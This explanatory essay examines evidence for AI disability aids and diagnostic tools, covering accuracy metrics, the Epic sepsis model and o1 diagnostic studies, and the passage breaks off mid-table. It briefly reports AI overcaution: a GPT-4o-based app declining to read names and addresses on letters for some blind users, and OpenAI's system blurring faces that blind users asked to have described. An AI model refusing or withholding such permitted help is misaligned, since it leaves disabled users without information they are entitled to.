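# AI as a disability aid and diagnostic aid: what has been shown to work, and how it differs from public chatbot use

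## What the tools are and how their accuracy is measured

Disabled people use artificial intelligence (AI) to have printed labels read aloud, to turn speech into captions and to speak when they can't rely on their own voice. Clinicians and patients use it to identify an illness or judge how soon it needs treatment. Phone apps described photographs for blind people, and hospitals ran software on scans, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers have since rebuilt many of these tools on the large models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, so a blind person reading a pill bottle and a student asking for help with an essay may now be using the same system. Whether the benefits of assistive use can be separated from the harms of general chatbot use depends partly on what the tools are and partly on what their published accuracy figures measure.

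### Three groups of tools

Assistive technology is any tool that increases, maintains or improves what a disabled person can do. This definition closely follows the wording of the US Assistive Technology Act, which *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a survey report for the American Foundation for the Blind, uses as its starting point. The most common AI example is image description. A blind person can photograph a tin with Microsoft's free app *Seeing AI* and hear what is in it. Captions turn speech into text, so a deaf employee can follow a video meeting. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a study of captioning between deaf and hearing people, lists Google Live Transcribe, Otter.ai and Zoom's live captions among the tools in ordinary use.

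Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers devices and methods that supplement or replace speech. Someone who cannot speak types or selects words, and a synthetic voice speaks them. AI can generate the voice and predict the next word. Other tools work from the person's own voice. When a man with Parkinson's disease dictates a text message, for example, the software has to recognize words affected by dysarthria, speech that is hard to understand because illness or injury affects the muscles that produce it. Google has worked on such speech since 2019 under the name Project Euphonia, according to *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* (Ghosh, 2025).

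Diagnostic aids help a clinician or patient work out which condition the patient has or how urgent it is. Some are image classifiers. For example, a clinic photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, and the program returns "refer" or "do not refer". Others are language models. A doctor pastes in the history, examination findings and blood results, and asks for a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

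A general-public chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational product offered to anyone for any purpose. The same person may use it to plan dinner and to ask about chest pain.

A single product can belong to more than one of these groups. In October 2026 Google added a mode called Guided Vision to Gemini Live, the part of its chatbot that talks with users about what their camera shows. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that blind users hear a description of what is in front of them and get spoken directions, such as to pan right or step back. Google developed the mode with the accessibility service Aira and more than 1,000 of its testers, so disabled people were much more involved than they usually are in developing a general chatbot. Keverenge also warns readers not to rely on it for navigation or obstacle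 detection, or in place of a white cane. Apple (2026) warns more broadly that nobody should rely on VoiceOver and Magnifier, its tools for blind and low-vision users, in high-risk situations or for diagnosing or treating any medical condition. The same announcement promotes them for reading scanned bills and personal records.

### Classifiers and general models

A task-specific classifier is built to answer one question, such as whether a retinal photograph shows disease. Its developers collect, say, a hundred thousand photographs that eye specialists have already graded, and adjust the program until its grades match the specialists' as closely as possible. Given a new photograph, the program computes a score, and a threshold fixed in advance converts the score into disease or no disease. The program can make two kinds of error, flagging a healthy eye or passing a diseased one. Lowering the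 threshold catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones. Without a separate check on its input, the program would also grade images that don't show a retina.

A general multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input. Developers train it on very large amounts of text and pictures, and it produces its answer as text, a word or part of a word at a time. Users can ask it anything, so the same model can read out a gas bill, match a shirt to trousers and assess a mole, even if nobody has tested it on moles. Because its answers don't come from a fixed list, its possible errors can't all be listed in advance. It may misread a digit, leave out a warning, or hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that neither the input nor the facts support. Most products also choose each word partly at random, so the same photograph and question can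 produce different answers.

Older apps for blind users relied on captioning models that turned a picture into a short description, but the user could not ask anything about it. Current apps run on general models. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) names Seeing AI, Be My AI and Envision as mainstream apps that have made the change. Be My Eyes, which makes Be My AI, says the app runs on OpenAI's GPT model. The user takes a picture, hears a description, taps "Ask more" to ask further questions, and can call a sighted volunteer if the answers do not help. On Google's Pixel phones, the Guided Frame camera feature used to report only how many faces were in the shot; according to the American Foundation for the Blind, it now uses Gemini to describe the scene.

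An app built on another company's model also takes on that company's restrictions. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) warned users of the test version that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. Blind users found this frustrating, since a sighted person gets the same information by looking.

### Accuracy and the reference standard

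Accuracy is how often a tool's output agrees with the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the right answer. For a scan, the standard might be a biopsy result or the judgment of several specialists. For captions, it is a transcript that people have checked against the recording.

The standard is often a matter of judgement itself. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare 298 things that patients had said with the flawed transcripts that speech recognition had made of them. Would the flaw have changed their understanding of the patient's condition? The two gave the same label (no impact, minimal or significant) in 79% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, came to 0.54. They then met and settled their differences, and the settled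 labels became the standard. On a test set of 50 cases, one clinician's original labels matched that standard 94% of the time and the other's 80%. An AI judge that the researchers built for the same task scored 90%. That is about as good as a clinician, and some of the missing 10% is probably disagreement among experts rather than plain error. (With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval also runs from 82% to 96%.)

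For a diagnostic aid, one overall percentage can be close to useless. If 1% of people have a disease, a program that clears everybody is 99% accurate and finds nobody. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of ill people that a test flags, and specificity, the share of well people that it clears. Neither answers the question that a person with a positive result will ask, which is how likely they are to be ill. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

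positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share ill) / (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share well)

Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and give it to 10,000 people.

| | 1% of people ill | 20% of people ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Well people | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Well but flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Everyone flagged | 585 | 2,200 |
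| Positive predictive value | about 15% | about 82% |

The test is identical in both columns. In the first, well people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among the well produces more than five false alarms for each true one. In the second, most alarms are true, but the test misses 200 ill people instead of 10. The second column is more like a specialist clinic, and the first more like an app that anyone can open. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the clinic and the app, because patients who reach a specialist tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

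This scheme does not suit language models that return a ranked list of diagnoses well. Studies usually count how often the right diagnosis appears on the list, so the score depends on whether it must come first or can appear anywhere in the top ten.

### Word error rate

For captions and other speech recognition the usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

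Word error rate counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. Suppose a pharmacist says "do not take this with alcohol" and the captioning software drops "not". The caption reverses the advice, but the error rate is about 17%, one word in six, the same as if the software had harmlessly dropped "this". If the missing "not" were the only mistake in a 1,000-word consultation, the rate would be just 0.1%. Ellis and colleagues give a similar example, in which "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding". They found that word error rate correlated only weakly with clinicians' judgements of risk, though their sample left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included many bad ones.

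A transcript with a lower word error rate can be worse than one with a higher rate. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competition to recognise impaired speech, compares two systems' transcripts of "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20%. The other wrote "how to spell exercise", which is perfectly clear but has an error rate of 40%. The competition's second measure, a meaning score fitted to human readers' ratings, gave the first transcript 42% and the second 90%. Still, across the 29 best systems the two measures ranked entries almost identically (a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect match). Word error rate therefore seems a reasonable way to choose between systems, even though it seems a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is safe to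 act on.

Word error rate also leaves out much of what caption readers care about, including punctuation, speaker labels, background sounds and delay. For *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated clips from live television. When the captions were synchronized with the sound, viewers rated automatic captions and the broadcasters' own about equally, although the automatic ones had half the word error rate (17% against 34%). Differences in error rate explained only about 15% of the variation in ratings between clips for automatic captions, against nearly half for the broadcasters' captions. Delay mattered more than error rate. Ratings of the broadcasters' captions fell from 5.1 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale when the researchers restored the original lag, typically 7 to 12 seconds.

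Published word error rates are comparable only if the researchers counted errors in the same way. The rate can exceed 100% if a program inserts enough spurious words, but Zheng and colleagues capped it at 100% for each utterance. They also scored each utterance against two transcripts, one with the speaker's stumbles and self-corrections and one without, and kept the lower error rate. That choice is reasonable for impaired speech, but it lowers the reported rate.

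### Reliability

A tool is reliable if its accuracy holds across repeated runs, rewordings, users, conditions and model versions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an evaluation of Seeing AI and OrCam, two reading aids from before the multimodal models, which read 100% of the words on flat printed matter such as magazines but 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Such a tool would score 91% on a test of nine magazine pages and one pill bottle with equal numbers of words on each. That score would be correct but wouldn't help someone sorting medicines, because the tool misses most of the words on pill bottles.

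A new version can also be worse for some users. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v2 got 18% of words wrong on impaired speech, and its successor, large-v3, got 23% wrong. The same version can behave differently for different users. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to identify names and addresses on letters for some blind participants, but read out salary details and medical labels with full names for others. Consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a tool can misread the same label in the same way every time.

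### Errors that the user cannot see

Blind people often can't check an AI tool's description for themselves, and a wrong description can sound just like a right one. Some errors are obvious. One participant in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. The errors that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe as hard to notice were plausible, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100 mg in place of 200 mg. They argue that the tools' conversational style adds to the problem, because people may take a long, specific, human-sounding answer as a sign that it is right. Users' own ratings of accuracy are therefore likely to be too high, because they don't account for unnoticed mistakes.

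Captions have the same problem. If a caption drops the "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol", the sentence is still grammatical, and a deaf reader can't check it against the audio. Many caption users have some hearing (57% of those in the study by Thompson and colleagues use audio along with captions), but they may not hear clearly enough to tell whether the speaker said "not". Blind users check descriptions with their other senses or ask a sighted person, which takes time and some of the independence that the tool was supposed to provide.

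Errors are easier to spot with some tools than with others. A woman with dysarthria who dictates a message knows what she meant to say and can correct the text if she can read the screen, so errors are more likely to make extra work for her than to go unnoticed. A radiologist can check a classifier's flag against the scan. A patient who describes a symptom to a chatbot usually has nothing to check the answer against until the illness develops or a clinician examines them.

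## Why success in a test does not show success in use

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot named the right illness in 95 of 100 written patient cases. The chatbot might also help a man at home with chest pain who cannot get an appointment, but the score alone does not establish that it would. The score is a reported capability, meaning what a developer or researcher says a system can do. Helping the man is a potential capability, which people infer from tests or from what they expect of the technology. It becomes a demonstrated capability only once someone has shown success with the intended users, on their own tasks, in the setting where they use the tool.

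### From a score to a benefit

The step from "it scored well" to "it helps these users" needs at least six more premises:

- The test inputs resemble the ones that users will give the system.
- Users can supply what the system needs and can act on its answer.
- Users will notice its errors, or can tolerate them.
- The comparison is with what users would otherwise have.
- The results hold across repeated runs and new versions.
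- Outcomes improve, and not only answers.

If the six premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 53% chance that all of them were true. The premises are not independent and each can be partly true, so this is only a rough illustration of how someone can find every step plausible and still be wrong about the conclusion.

Test inputs are often unlike real ones. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a report by a Stanford-Harvard research network, including a review of more than 500 medical AI studies. Nearly half of those studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. In one experiment, researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading systems fell, in some cases by more than a third.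 Those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well answer the rewritten questions correctly, but even a perfect score would not show how well a model performs with patients.

In *AI medical chatbots*, the doctor Helen Salisbury (2026) points out that real patients, unlike exam questions, rarely mention every relevant symptom at the start and add distracting details because they don't know what matters. She likens tests on simulated patients to tests of a drug in a dish, and cites an experiment in which chatbots talking to real people reached the right diagnosis only 35% of the time. The researchers asked why humans fail when they use these tools, but Salisbury questions whether the humans are the ones failing. The patient gets a wrong answer either way, though the distinction matters to developers because they can train a model to ask better questions but cannot retrain the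 public. Even a right answer is of little use if the patient can't act on it, as when the advice is to see a specialist this week and the wait is three months.

Blind and deaf users often can't notice an AI tool's errors, but people with full access to the evidence miss them too. Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI recommendations, even though they could have detected the mistakes, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. A tool that is right most of the time can therefore still cause harm when it is wrong, especially if people have stopped checking it because of its good record.

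A test can understate or overstate a system's usefulness, depending on what the system is compared with. Developers often compare diagnostic systems with specialists, but many patients have no specialist to ask, and a system that performs worse than a specialist may still be far better than a web search. Automatic captions may look impressive compared with no captions, but poor compared with the work of a human captioner whom an employer is about to dismiss. Sometimes a correct answer also doesn't change what a person does. If a chatbot correctly tells a woman that her rash is eczema, but she was going to buy the same cream anyway, she gains nothing except perhaps some reassurance.

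### Six levels of evidence

Radiology had this problem long before language models existed. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the evidence for a scan into six levels. The table applies these levels to AI software that reads chest scans and lists the premises that each level mainly tests.

| Level | What researchers ask | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear, and does the software give the same output twice? | Results hold across runs |
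| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How many ill patients does it flag, and how many well ones does it clear? | Test inputs resemble real ones, provided that the scans come from ordinary patients |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the doctor's view of what is wrong? | Users can supply what the system needs, and they notice its errors |
| 4. Management plan | Does the patient get different treatment? | Users can act on the answer |
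| 5. Patient outcomes | Does the patient live longer or suffer less? | Outcomes improve, and the remaining errors are tolerable |
| 6. Costs and benefits to society | Is the tool worth its cost? | The tool beats what people would otherwise have |

Success at each lower level is necessary for success at the higher levels but does not guarantee it. A sharp image may still not let anyone tell a tumour from a scar. An accurate result may only confirm what the doctor already thought. It may change the diagnosis to another disease that needs the same treatment, or lead to a new treatment that does not work. Even a scan that saves lives may cost so much that the hospital could have saved more lives by spending the money on nurses.

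Levels 3 to 5 all measure a change, so researchers need to know what would have happened without the tool. Accuracy tests do not need this comparison, which is one reason they are cheaper and more common. The scheme also assumes that a doctor stands between the tool and the patient. When a patient consults a chatbot directly, "diagnostic thinking" has to mean the patient's own beliefs, and the "management plan" is whatever they decide to do next.

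*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy at any of these levels for 64 of 100 AI products on sale in Europe. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) extends the 1991 scheme to seven levels and includes assessment in the hospital that will use the tool. Hundreds of American hospitals would have benefited from such an assessment before they adopted a warning system for sepsis.

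### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment is very important. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record every 15 minutes. Staff got an alert if the score passed a threshold.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

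Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. That leaves 843 true alarms, a positive predictive value of 12%. Most of those patients were already getting antibiotics in time. Only 183 were not, about one for every 38 stays the model flagged. That is probably the most useful number in the study, because it estimates what the alerts could have added to existing care.

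The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan researchers' to the reference standard. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after staff had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two groups differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

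The model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the risk score rises. The score may be right, but the doctor learns nothing from it. So Epic's figure could be correct by Epic's own standard and still be a poor guide to whether an alert would help the person receiving it.

The weak result in Michigan fits the wider evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines three studies of the same model, with more than 900,000 records, and reports an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between sites. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the review reports a pooled AUC of 0.70, compared with Epic's own 0.73, so a developer's figure can also hold up fairly well.

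Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after it went live.

| | Epic's own AUC | AUC in outside tests |
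|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.65 across three studies |
| Version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems |

This time the results matched the developer's figures, and version 2 beat version 1 at every site. It also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to act. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. At Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model cannot give reliable scores without one.

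A model's test result also depends heavily on what researchers count. For *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. They first used only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to about 24. The first method leaves out false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours and have less time to set off a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts, and when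 the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

Part of this fall is probably because the Boston hospitals ran an untuned version of the model. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had all tuned it, and a comparable calculation there with a 12-hour window gave 0.75 to 0.85. Still, nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figure is closer to their experience than the figure for whole stays.

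### Assuming that the tool works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the first sepsis model as an example of insufficient testing before release. More broadly, it argues that people discuss the ethics of AI products without asking whether the products work, and that critics do this as much as salespeople. People arguing over whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, for example, may assume that it can pick good employees at all. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

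"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 failures of AI systems from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: tasks that no system could do, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and false or inflated claims. In one engineering case, Idaho built a formula in 2011 to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and many then saw their allowances cut sharply. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, and the disclosure showed that its builders had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors. The officials who heard appeals felt that they had no authority to question the formula's results. In a case of breakdown after release, someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, and a language model presented a list of things *not* to do as the answer.

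Comparisons with doctors can also be unreliable. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading software with clinicians. The median number of clinicians was four, and a group that small may happen to be unusually weak, which would make the software look better than it is.

Raji and colleagues selected cases in which AI had failed, so their collection doesn't show how often AI fails. Their paper also predates ChatGPT, and its scepticism about what language models can do now looks excessive. But their main demand, that sellers show a product works before they sell it, does not depend on that scepticism. If anything, it matters more with capable models, because a strong general record makes it easier to assume that a particular use will work.

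Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how this assumption gets into an argument. A speaker begins with a possibility ("if we could stop ageing"), then drops the "if" and makes a demand on the present ("anyone who opposes the research is complicit in deaths"). Nordmann accepts that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But dropping the "if" makes supporting the research a duty, however unlikely the research is to succeed. It also requires sceptics to justify their doubts before promoters have produced any evidence.

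Nordmann, writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, took one example from assistive technology. Totally immobilised patients could spell out words through a brain implant at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or five letters, a minute four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two data points are consistent with very different forecasts. If the speed kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would reach about four words a minute by 2020. If it kept multiplying twentyfold every four years, they would overtake normal speech (about 150 words a minute) by around 2013. Nordmann called the progress impressive, and the demonstrated speed of five letters a minute was valuable for someone who could not otherwise communicate.

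Wong and colleagues did not design their sepsis study to measure deaths, so the model's effect on mortality is unknown. The median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying these figures to estimate lives saved would assume that staff respond to an alert that is wrong at least 74% of the time, that they treat the patient sooner as a result, and that earlier treatment helps these patients as much as it helps patients on average.

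Nordmann's critique applies less strongly to tools that people already use than to immortality. Tools that read labels already exist, and the gap between test and use is much smaller. Preparing for an uncertain benefit can also be sensible if the benefit would be large and the preparation takes few resources.

In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) offer a more practical approach. They agree with Nordmann that ethicists should question promises about technology, but they think it is not enough to check whether the technology is feasible. A promise usually also includes claims that people will be able to use the technology and that it is desirable. One of their examples is a chip for testing sperm at home. Its developers expected that it would count cells reliably, that men could manage the test in private, and that this would be less awkward and cheaper than a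 laboratory visit. A laboratory comparison could settle only the first expectation. With today's AI models, feasibility is often the easiest of the three claims to establish, and developers may be tempted to leave the other two untested.

### Objections to waiting for proof

By the time a trial's results are published, the model it tested is often out of date. Handler concedes this about many of the studies in the Stanford-Harvard report. A failure in a 2024 test is therefore weak evidence that a model from late 2026 would fail, and Epic's second version did fix much of what was wrong with the first. But people don't always get the new version. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model. New versions can also be worse for some users, as Whisper's was for people with impaired speech. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of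 real tasks from real users whenever the model changes. Slower studies with people could then focus on what changes less with each release, such as whether users trust a wrong answer.

Delay can also harm people who have no alternative, and this seems the most serious objection. A simple calculation helps to show how far it goes. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right in actual use, *B* the gain from a right answer, and *H* the harm from a wrong one, with both measured against what would happen without the tool. The tool does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means:

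*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the tool only has to be right more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the tool has to be right more than 90% of the time, and if it does 99 times as much, more than 99%. Having no alternative raises the benefit of each right answer, *B*, so the tool can be less accurate and still be useful. For a blind man alone with two identical tins, even a mediocre label reader is better than guessing. But having nobody else to ask can also raise the harm of a wrong answer, *H*, because if the app misreads the dose on a bottle, no neighbour is there to catch the mistake. The calculation also depends on accuracy in use, which a test on other people's inputs does not measure.

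The same formula explains why a label reader does not need the evidence that a cancer test needs. Opening peaches instead of soup is a small loss, and the user soon finds out. Reading the label correctly also provides nearly all the benefit, so accuracy is a good measure of success in use. A study in which blind people photographed their own groceries would probably be enough, without a trial of health outcomes. But people also use the same app to read pill bottles, where *H* is much larger and older reading aids missed most of the words. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the task, and one app may have to meet several standards.

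Disabled adults have the same right as anyone else to take risks that others think unwise. A blind woman may prefer a fast, fallible description to waiting for a sighted volunteer, and forbidding that would be patronising. This is a strong argument against banning such tools, but a much weaker one against measuring how well they work. She can choose better if she knows how often the tool is wrong on tasks like hers, and she can't learn this from experience if she can't see the errors. The argument also covers only risks that people choose for themselves. Patients in Michigan did not choose the sepsis model, and disabled people in Idaho did not choose the formula that set how much assistance they received.

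### Missing proof of benefit

A lack of proof that a product helps also doesn't prove that it doesn't help. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed tests of the 64 radiology products, so those products had not been shown to fail. Some of them probably worked well. Likewise, nobody has shown whether Epic's second model saves lives, but that doesn't mean it saves none.

A trial that finds no clear benefit may just be too small. Suppose a tool halves the share of people who make serious medication mistakes, from 20% to 10%. A trial comparing 50 people who use the tool with 50 who don't would still miss the improvement about 70% of the time, by the usual standard of statistical significance. To support the claim that a tool doesn't work, a trial has to be large enough to rule out a benefit that users would care about. This is especially difficult for rare disabilities, where researchers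 may struggle to find even 50 participants.

Bad results at the lower levels are more informative than missing results at the higher ones. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics observes in *ESR Essentials* that there is little point in calculating a tool's cost-effectiveness if it is unreliable or inaccurate. This applies to tools that fail on real inputs, but not to every tool with an unimpressive score. Epic's first model was weak, but it still identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive timely treatment.

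People who must decide without a good trial can make an estimate from similar tools, how closely the test resembled the use, and how much harm a mistake could do. Nordmann criticises the inference that a technology is as likely as not because nobody can rule it out, and the same criticism applies to assuming even odds for a benefit that nobody has measured. The estimate for a free app that reads soup tins is favourable enough that a blind person has little reason to wait for a trial. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, a mistake can be fatal, so a high score on written cases is a much weaker reason to rely on it.

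## Diagnostic systems tested on written cases and stored records

The cheapest way to test a diagnostic system is to have it work alone on vignettes (written patient cases) or the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. Researchers score its answers against the diagnosis or level of urgency that doctors settled on. Because every system can get the same cases, this design works well for comparing systems with each other and with doctors who read the same text. It can also expose weaknesses before any patient relies on the system.

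A study that tests a diagnostic system on written cases or stored records reaches only level 2, diagnostic accuracy, on Fryback and Thornbury's scale. A high score is therefore a reported capability, no matter how realistic the cases are.

### OpenAI's o1 on published cases and emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments on o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. One experiment used 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of puzzling hospital patients. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on such cases since the 1950s. For each case, o1-preview, the early release of the model, listed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis came first in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on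 the list in 78%. In 98% of cases, the list included a diagnosis that was correct, very close or potentially helpful.

The conferences are public, so the model may have learned some of the answers in training. To check this, the researchers compared cases from before and after the model's training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 80% of the older cases and 74% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging from those percentages, only about 34 of the 143 cases were new, too few to rule out that memorization modestly raised the score. Another experiment used six cases that had never been released. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors with their usual references, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

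The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full release of o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses for three points in each patient's stay. The table shows how often their lists included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
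|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the two physicians about 42 and 38. By admission, o1 led the better physician by only two patients, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Two physicians are also a very small sample. At admission their scores differed by nine percentage points, three times o1's lead over the better one, so a stronger pair might well have beaten o1. The 12-point lead at triage is harder to attribute to the choice of physicians.

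Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and they gave the same grade only 54% of the time. The researchers say the blinding worked, because one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the first grader correctly named the source of 15% of the lists, which suggests that nearly all of that grader's guesses were right. If that grader liked or disliked the model's style, this could have shifted its score slightly.

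The 55% does not show how often emergency doctors diagnose patients correctly on arrival, because the two physicians read text, as o1 did, and could not look at the patient, hear how distressed they sounded or ask another question. Triage staff also mostly decide who needs care first, rather than name the disease. Brodeur and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) emphasized the experiment's realism. The records were real, which is a big improvement on exam questions, but doctors had already treated these patients, and staff had already questioned them and written down what mattered.

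A preprint of the same work, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), called the model's abilities "superhuman". The journal version, published 16 months later, says the model "outperformed physician baselines", which is closer to what the researchers measured. OpenAI had replaced o1 by then, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. That seems very likely for this kind of task, since o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 89% of 70 conference cases, compared with 73% for the older GPT-4.

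Progress was less clear on diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or human doctors. Naming the final diagnosis and listing the alternatives are separate skills. If a man has chest pain after dinner, "heartburn" may be the right answer, but a safe list also includes a heart attack. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, measure the two skills separately in their PrIME-LLM study (Rao and colleagues, 2026). This is more informative than one overall score, because a model can improve at naming the final diagnosis while its lists still leave out dangerous possibilities.

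### General models against specialised clinical tools

Many doctors now look things up in AI tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, while others use general chatbots. Two studies from June 2026 compared the two kinds of tool and reached opposite conclusions.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used two public question sets, MedQA and HealthBench, and 100 questions that clinicians at the New York hospital system NYU Langone had put to its internal GPT chatbot. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew its questions from OpenEvidence itself. Its main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons that a system won minus the share it lost.

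| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' questions | 100, from a hospital's GPT chatbot | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Physician judges | 12 | 149, matched to the question's specialty |
| Method | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
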